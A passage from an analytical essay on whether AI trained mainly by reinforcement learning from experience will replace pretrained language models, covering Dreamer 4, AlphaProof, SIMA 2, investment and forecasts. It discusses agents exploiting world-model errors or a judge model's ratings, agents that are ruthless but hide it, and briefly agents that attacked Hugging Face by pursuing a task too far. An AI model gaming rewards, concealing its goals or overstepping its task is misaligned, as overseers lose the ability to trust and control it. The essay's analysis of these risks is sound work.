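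People designed DreamerV3's learning rule, but Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a machine to discover one in DiscoRL, published in Nature in 2025. Many agents learned many games from scratch while another network set the targets for updating their policies and predictions, and training adjusted that network to increase the agents' reward. The resulting rule beat all existing rules on the standard set of Atari games and outperformed several leading algorithms in games not used to discover it. Some of the predictions it trains have no meaning chosen in advance, so designers would know less about what such an agent is estimating than they do with an ordinary value function.

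### From recordings: Dreamer 4

Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft without playing it. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, used 2,541 hours of video in which paid players' mouse and keyboard actions were recorded. Training had three stages:

1. The network learned to predict the next video frames from the previous frames and the player's actions.
2. It learned to copy what players did when they completed one of 20 tasks, such as mining iron, and to predict the reward for each task.
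3. It practised the tasks by RL inside its own predictions.

In the last stage, each update made actions more likely if they turned out better than the critic had estimated and less likely if worse. The update ignored the size of the difference, so a 30-point difference counted no more than a 1-point difference. That would weaken the effect of a very large reward, such as the one from the warehouse robot's switch. The update also penalized the policy for moving away from a frozen copy of itself that imitated the human players.

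In 1,000 hour-long test games of Minecraft, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of games, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. Google's Gemma 3, a pretrained vision and language model, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games after being trained only to imitate human players. People planned the order in which Dreamer 4 pursued items during the tests and gave it that order as a fixed list of prompts.

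OpenAI's earlier Minecraft agent, VPT, started by imitating human play and then, in one version, had a great deal of RL:

| Agent | Hours of human play | Hours of its own play | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0 | 1,400 | Diamonds in every training run, with simplified controls |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,500 | 0 | Diamonds in 0.7% of games |
| VPT, imitation only | 272,500 | 0 | Occasionally a wooden pickaxe |
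| VPT, imitation then RL | 272,500 | 194,000 | Diamonds and diamond pickaxes |

The table doesn't support a ranking of the methods, because their controls and measures of success differ. It does show that an agent can succeed without human data in a simulated world that takes little compute to run, at least if someone supplies the intermediate rewards.

### From a pretrained model: AlphaProof and SIMA 2

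Silver and Sutton's main example of learning from experience, AlphaProof, belongs in this group. In their essay, they mention about 100,000 human proofs as its starting point. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, the full account by Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), describes a starting point with much more human data. The network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then to imitate 300,000 individual steps from human-written proofs.

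AlphaProof then trained with reinforcement learning in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step of a proof. A language model translated about a million ordinary mathematics problems into some 80 million Lean statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove. Mistranslations did no harm, because AlphaProof could still practice on the resulting statements.

The agent loses 1 point for each step of a proof, which favours short proofs. If a proof splits into separate parts, only the longest part counts. With one part of three steps and another of five, the score from that point is −5 instead of −8, which encourages the agent to divide problems into parts of similar difficulty. As in AlphaZero, a network suggests moves and a search explores them.

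For a hard problem, AlphaProof can also generate variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and train on those before trying again. Hubert and colleagues measured how much the extra computing helped, counting it in hours or days on one TPU, a Google chip for AI:

| Computing per problem | Past Olympiad problems solved | University competition problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
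| 12 hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days of training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 days of training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days of training on variants of the problem. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Google's Gemini model supplied hundreds of guesses for AlphaProof to test.

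RL seems to have given AlphaProof new abilities as well as a better success rate at things it could already do. The final agent solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 search simulations, a level earlier versions couldn't reach even with vastly more search. This is evidence against generalizing Yue and colleagues' finding that RL mostly brings out what a base model can already produce. However, AlphaProof had an exact checker and 80 million problems, and few other subjects offer either.

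SIMA 2 is a more general agent. It plays three-dimensional video games by watching the screen and using a keyboard and mouse, and it follows instructions in everyday language, such as "go to the campfire". Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (*SIMA 2*, 2025) started with a small Gemini model and trained it mostly on recordings of human play. In some recordings, one person gave instructions while another carried them out. The team then trained the model with RL on tasks whose success a program could check.

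SIMA 2 came close to experienced human players in the games it had trained on, and about doubled its predecessor's success rate. The Gemini model without this training completed 3.2% of the tasks. In Minecraft, which was not among its training games, SIMA 2 completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 categories.

The SIMA Team also taught the agent to stop when it finishes a task. The training examples include moments with no action after a task is done, and some tests allow only a few more actions once the goal is reached. Developers who want a steerable assistant therefore have a reason to train against goals that continue after the task is done, at least for products like this one.

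### What remains of the human start

Byrnes's argument about imitation depends on whether a system could have got its motives from people. DreamerV3 and the agents trained with DiscoRL's rule have no human behaviour to copy, and neither would Silver's planned superlearner.

A system trained on recordings may or may not learn to imitate people. V-JEPA 2 uses its videos only to predict events, whereas Dreamer 4 starts as an imitator, and a penalty for departing from human play keeps its policy close to the human players' throughout reinforcement learning. Other designers could use such a penalty to preserve more important human habits, but it would also limit the discoveries that Silver and Sutton hope for.

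Pretrained systems keep the most from human text, though what they keep depends on the text. AlphaProof was pretrained on mathematics and code, which contain few examples of kindness or cruelty. SIMA 2 was built on Gemini, a general model that can hold a conversation. Its developers kept mixing Gemini's original kind of training data with the game recordings, and found this crucial for preserving the model's abilities. Byrnes's commenter similarly suggested that developers keep training a model's character while it learns from results.

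The mixture only partly worked. Compared with the original Gemini model, SIMA 2 scored about 15% lower on a mathematics test, 20% lower on a science test and 8% lower on a programming test. It is not clear that RL caused these drops, since the mathematics score had fallen by 25% after the imitation stage and then partly recovered. The tests cover knowledge and reasoning, so they don't show whether the model kept its manners or concern for users.

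### Four obstacles

**Rare rewards.** An agent can't learn from trial and error until one of its trials succeeds. If it must pick the right one of ten actions eight times in a row before it gets any reward, random play succeeds about once in 100 million attempts. People helped the systems above get around this by supplying DreamerV3's 12 milestones, the recordings for VPT and Dreamer 4, and the million problems behind AlphaProof's training.

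Pursuing a goal can also make exploration worse. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes a test by LeCun and two colleagues of whether a model could work out the joint angles of a simulated robot arm from images. When the training images covered the possible positions evenly, the model scored about 0.95 out of 1. When the images came from an agent pursuing a goal, the score never exceeded 0.5, because the agent visited only a narrow range of positions. An agent that explores only where it has found reward may end up with a poor model of everything else, including the situations where a long-term planner would most need a good one.

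Silver and Sutton want agents that learn throughout their lives, but standard neural networks gradually lose the ability to learn. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare et al., Nature, 2024), which Sutton co-authored, demonstrates this with a network trained to tell two kinds of image apart, then two other kinds, and so on through thousands of pairs. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a simple linear model achieves. The paper's remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small fraction of the network's least-used units to random values, which lets it go on learning.

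A related problem is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills while learning new ones. SIMA 2's lower test scores are a mild case. Sutton considers forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, according to Sequoia Capital. But the 2024 experiments used networks far smaller than a large language model, so the evidence doesn't yet justify his confidence. It is also unclear how constant resetting would affect a learned goal. A goal stored in heavily used units might survive for years, while one that rarely matters might be erased.

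**Slow feedback.** DreamerV3 gathered its 1,400 hours of play by running 64 copies of the game at once. A single robot would need about 58 days without a break to gather as much experience, and 22 years to match VPT's 194,000 hours. Hafner and colleagues add that a half-trained robot can be dangerous, and that someone has to reset the scene and judge the result after each attempt. A health agent learning from its user's sleep would get feedback even more slowly, since the user sleeps only once a night.

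Practising inside a world model avoids the wait but depends on the model being accurate. A human player completed 14 of 16 building and crafting tasks inside Dreamer 4's world model. But the model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. An agent that practises there for long enough may learn to exploit such errors, much as Byrnes fears a planner would exploit a faulty critic. Sutton and Javed object to synthetic data in general, calling it "a big mistake" and arguing that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent must keep correcting its approximations against the real world.

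**Rewards for open-ended tasks.** Lean can check a proof, and a game often displays a message when a player succeeds, but no such automatic check exists for a task like "make the village look nicer". The SIMA Team tried using Gemini as the judge. In a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had never played, Gemini scored videos of its attempts from 0 to 100, with 50 as a pass. The team had adjusted the scoring instructions so that the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of examples. After several rounds of training on its own scored attempts, the agent reached passing scores across the whole fixed set of tasks, and sometimes scored higher than people. In the full version, Gemini also generates the tasks.

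This is a promising way to learn without more demonstrations, but the agent learns to get a good rating from Gemini on a video, which may differ from doing the task. It also brings back the influence of human text, since even an agent that started from scratch would absorb human standards if a language model judged its work. But the agent would learn those standards as a way to earn a score, and Byrnes expects that kind of influence to produce indifference.

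### The new companies

The companies founded to pursue these ideas have not yet added to this evidence. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Ineffable Intelligence was still arranging its computing power in June 2026. In September it added six cofounders, including Junhyuk Oh, who led the work on DiscoRL. Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company intends to build superintelligence with the methods DeepMind used for games.

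AMI Labs had neither a product nor a research result when it announced its funding in March, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. In September one of its vice-presidents, Michael Rabbat, said it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. Oak Lab, which Sutton and Javed founded, has described its aims but does not appear to have published results from a trained agent. The test Byrnes described, which uses a model trained by RL from a random start, would need an agent general enough to be ruthless, and nobody has reported building one.

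## How likely the shift is

Forecasts of whether experience-driven systems will displace language models are hard to compare, because people use "new paradigm" for anything from a better memory to the end of language models. It helps to pick a moment, say the first time AI systems do nearly all intellectual work better than people, and ask where the leading systems of that time got their abilities. There are three broad answers:

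- Replacement: experience-driven systems have taken over, and pretraining on human text contributes little or nothing. Silver's superlearner and Sutton's OaK would fit. So would LeCun's planner, which learns mainly from recordings but doesn't start out as an imitation of people.
- Hybrid: systems still start with human text, but much of their ability comes from RL on top of it, as with AlphaProof.
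- Pretraining-led: human text still supplies most of the ability, and RL mainly makes it more reliable.

Today's models fall somewhere between the hybrid and pretraining-led descriptions. Genewein and colleagues write that the later stages of training, which often include RL on synthetic tasks, have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining or more, though this doesn't show how much of a model's ability comes from those stages. They separate evolutions of the current approach, such as better working memory and learning that continues after release, from paradigm shifts, such as starting with RL instead of text or giving a system an explicit world model. Evolutions alone could lead to a hybrid future, but replacing pretraining on human text would need a paradigm shift, which they consider "near impossible" to predict.

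Their figures also suggest why RL is likely to keep growing. The computing power used in the largest training runs has risen about fourfold a year, and they cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Three more years at that rate would mean 64 times as much computing power for roughly the same text. Developers could use it to train bigger models, but those need more data to train well. Genewein and colleagues suggest that systems could generate the missing data by acting in simulations and in the real world. This is close to what Silver and Sutton propose, but developers could still start from human text.

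### Where the money is going

Two companies developing alternatives to language models each raised about $1 billion in 2026. Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion. Kahn calls it Europe's largest ever seed investment (a company's first substantial sale of shares). AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Oak Lab was still in its earliest stages in July, when *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Nichols, 2026) reported its founding without giving a funding amount.

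OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round in 2025, nearly 19 times as much as Ineffable and AMI combined. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade.

Most of this spending would be just as useful if future systems combined pretraining on text with learning from experience. A data centre that trains a network on text can also train it by RL. If a small rival found a better method, a language-model company could copy it using chips it already owns. The spending is therefore better evidence about which companies will build the leading systems than about how they will train them.

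In the first of his *Foom & Doom* essays, from 2025, Byrnes argues that a simpler and much more powerful way of learning is still undiscovered, and that a small group could take it from unimpressive results to superintelligence with very little further research. If he is right, funding totals would give almost no warning. Sutton hopes to need far less computing power, though nobody has shown that his goal can be reached. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*, his company's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

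It is also hard to tell what the investors believe. If a company would be worth $1 trillion if its method became the standard and nothing otherwise, a 0.5% chance of success would justify a $5 billion valuation. This ignores delays and later share sales. A company can also earn money without any shift. LeCun wants AMI to work with businesses in manufacturing, biomedicine and robotics, according to The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, and a good world model could be valuable there even if language models still did everything else.

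Some investors have a financial stake in both approaches. Nvidia, which sells chips to the language-model companies, invested in AMI. In early 2026, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were also in talks to invest in Ineffable, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise funding, so a count of such start-ups would exaggerate the trend.

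The funding does show that well-informed people consider the question open. Investors bought shares in AMI even though LeBrun says it is starting with fundamental research and won't have a product in three months or revenue in six.

### What researchers expect

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published the survey that sceptics of language models cite most often. TechSpot reported that 76% of the 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people's abilities.

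This is weaker support for a replacement than it seems. The question was whether more of the current approach would be enough. A researcher who wants to throw out pretraining would answer no, and so would one who thinks language models only need a way to keep learning after release. According to The Decoder, the accompanying panel report listed several shortcomings of current systems, including weak long-term planning, no continual learning and no structured memory of past events. Genewein and colleagues think the current approach could evolve to overcome most of these. The survey therefore doesn't show how many of the 76% who answered no expect a replacement and how many expect the hybrid future.

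About 67% of the respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies, as van der Weij noted in a forum post, so few of them can have worked with the strongest unreleased models. They also answered before the coding agents of 2026 existed. But Genewein and colleagues still describe a "relatively broad consensus" in 2026 that the present recipe won't reach human-level AGI, so the doubt has persisted through more than a year of rapid progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review from April, treats the question as one of the main points on which forecasters disagree. Some think scaling with incremental improvements will be enough, and others expect limits that scaling can't overcome.

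Well-known researchers disagree along similar lines, though the sceptics don't all predict the same thing. Silver, Sutton and LeCun want to replace current methods. In a WIRED interview quoted by Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, Silver compared human data to a fossil fuel that provided an amazing shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable fuel. Sutton says current deep learning methods need "not more tweaks, but fundamentally new ideas", and puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital. LeCun conceded to WIRED that language models are becoming very good at writing code, and gave no date for AMI's first world model.

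Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence to explore approaches beyond large language models, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models before founding Core Automation, thinks continual learning is one of the last missing pieces. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis also mentions continual learning, and expects AGI around 2030, perhaps after one or two more big breakthroughs, according to Faster, Please!'s *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*. A pretrained model that kept learning from experience would fit both Tworek's and Hassabis's views, and would be a hybrid that learns from both human text and experience.

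Many researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, and some at DeepMind, still think language models can advance AI a great deal further. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in a 2024 essay that powerful AI would probably resemble today's language models in form, though he allowed that its architecture or training might differ. Most of the people on both sides lead companies whose value depends on their being right, so a count of famous names for and against would be nearly worthless, but their reasons are still useful.

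DeepMind returned to the subject in November 2026 with *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), which describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence: larger models, new paradigms, many agents working together, and AI that improves itself. The report Genewein wrote with colleagues adds that these can happen in parallel. According to the Russian summary *Что будет после AGI* (2026), the essay says scientists haven't agreed whether the weaknesses of current models require fundamentally new approaches or only further development of existing ones. It also says that running more human-level agents, faster, might be enough for some forms of superintelligence. So DeepMind, where much of the research behind experience-driven learning took place, treats a new paradigm as one possible route, not a requirement.

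### What better language models do to the odds

Genewein and colleagues expect paradigm shifts when researchers reach the limits of the current approach. In 2026 there has been little sign of those limits. The recent achievements they list include a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts generated in one batch, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Silver and Sutton thought human data was running out in mathematics and coding, among other fields, yet systems that began with human data have since advanced a great deal in both.

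RL probably contributed to this progress, so the progress makes a hybrid future more likely but doesn't show that pretraining alone would have been enough. It also weakens the case for starting over. A company would switch only if the new method beat products that many people had spent years refining, and no system that learned from scratch is close to doing that outside games and simulations.

Sutton objects that generative AI can imitate but can't evaluate its own output, so it can't make real discoveries. Many of the new mathematical manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, which ordinary software could check. His objection is much stronger in fields without such a checker, such as running a company or designing a drug, and those are also the fields where an agent would find it hardest to learn from experience.

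Byrnes discussed the same progress in an early 2026 interview with Liron, host of the podcast Doom Debates. He said he used to predict that language models would plateau but had stopped using the word, because chess engines also keep getting better at chess. He now says that language models will never match the human brain in some respects. He conceded that he would have underestimated what they can do if asked to guess beforehand. But he still expects them to struggle in areas that no human has explored and no training data covers.

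This version of the forecast is harder to refute, because the training data is enormous and success on any task that resembles it doesn't count against the forecast. Liron objected that an AI that can program almost anything is formidable whether or not its programs are novel. The mathematical results are a better test, since a new proof isn't on the internet. If they hold up, they count somewhat against Byrnes's forecast, though mathematics provides exact feedback and most unexplored fields don't.

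Byrnes also put the chance of doom at 90%, with many caveats, and said he was more pessimistic than Liron because he expects a different paradigm. That figure depends on whether the new systems arrive, how they would behave, and how people would respond, so it isn't an estimate of how likely the shift is.

Better language models could also help researchers invent a replacement sooner. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (August 2026) reported that laboratories and investors were increasingly organizing around the possibility that AI is starting to improve itself. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, had left the company to lead work on self-improving AI at OpenAI. A machine has already discovered one successful learning rule, the one used in DiscoRL, and an automated researcher could try far more ideas than a small company can.

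There are reasons to doubt that this would work quickly. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, some sceptics think current systems cannot invent the architectures that would surpass them. Genewein and colleagues describe an "evaluation problem", in which self-improvement may stall if there is no reliable way to tell which changes are improvements. New learning methods are especially vulnerable to this problem, because a method may look mediocre in a small experiment and show its advantage only at a scale that is expensive to test.

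Some invented numbers show how the two effects might compare. Suppose human researchers have a 3% chance each year of finding a method that could replace pretraining. Their chance over ten years is then 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. If automated research made the search three times as productive, the yearly chance would be 9% and the ten-year chance about 61%. But if the success of language models also led laboratories to halve their effort on alternatives, the yearly chance would be 4.5% and the ten-year chance about 37%. In this example automation matters more than complacency, but cutting effort by more than two-thirds would reverse that.

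Most automated researchers would also belong to language-model companies, which would want them to improve pretraining and RL first. Automation therefore raises the chance that training methods change, but only part of that increase comes from a higher chance that they are replaced. A new method might also be found but not adopted, particularly if its inventors can see that it is dangerous.

### Adding up the three futures

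We can make one estimate that covers both how likely the shift is and what the resulting systems would be like. We multiply the probability of each future by the chance that its leading systems would have all three properties of the optimizer picture, then add the results. The numbers below only illustrate the method and don't come from a survey or a model.

| Future | Chance of this future | Chance of all three properties in it | Contribution |
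|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Hybrid | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Pretraining-led | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.30 |

Replacement gets the highest chance of the three properties because LeCun's and Sutton's designs plan far ahead for one total cost or reward. Its chance is 0.6 rather than near 1 because agents such as those in XLand became broadly skilled while taking their goals from outside. The figure for hybrid systems is a compromise because the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's coding agent made Liron slightly more hopeful because it did long tasks well, then stopped and waited for the next command. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face a few months later pursued their assignment much too far.

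The hybrid future contributes half of the total because it is the most probable future in this example, even though a hybrid system is only half as likely as a replacement to have the three properties. Someone who worries only about Silver's superlearner would ignore 0.18 of the 0.30 total.

It also matters which number people study. If further experiments raised the hybrid figure from 0.3 to 0.5, the total would rise to 0.40. For the same increase, the chance of replacement would have to rise from 0.2 to about 0.47, with the chances of the other two futures shrinking in proportion. Surveys and funding rounds are evidence only about how likely each future is, not about what goals the systems would have, so even a perfect forecast of the shift would leave much of the disagreement unresolved.

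People's totals can differ widely. A reader who agreed with Byrnes might give replacement 0.8, the hybrid future 0.15 and the pretraining-led one 0.05, and raise the chance of the three properties after a replacement to 0.9, for a total of about 0.77. A reader who expected language models to go on improving and behaving well might give the same three futures 0.05, 0.45 and 0.5, put the chance of the three properties in each at 0.6, 0.1 and 0.02, and get a total of less than 0.09. The chance of a catastrophe also depends on what the systems' goals are and how capable they become, so neither total measures it.

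The calculation treats the two columns as independent, but they are not fully so. If early experience-driven agents were visibly ruthless, developers might retreat to hybrids, which would lower the chance of replacement. If the agents were ruthless but hid it, as Byrnes fears, their commercial success would raise that chance. The replacements that reach the market would therefore be the ones that look safe, and the figure of 0.6 has to apply to those.

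The estimate also covers only the first systems that outperform people, and a replacement could come later. If a hybrid or pretraining-led system that gets there first has a 40% chance of eventually being replaced, the overall chance of a replacement is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.52. People would have very capable language models to help them with a later replacement, which might make it safer if those models could be trusted to judge its design.
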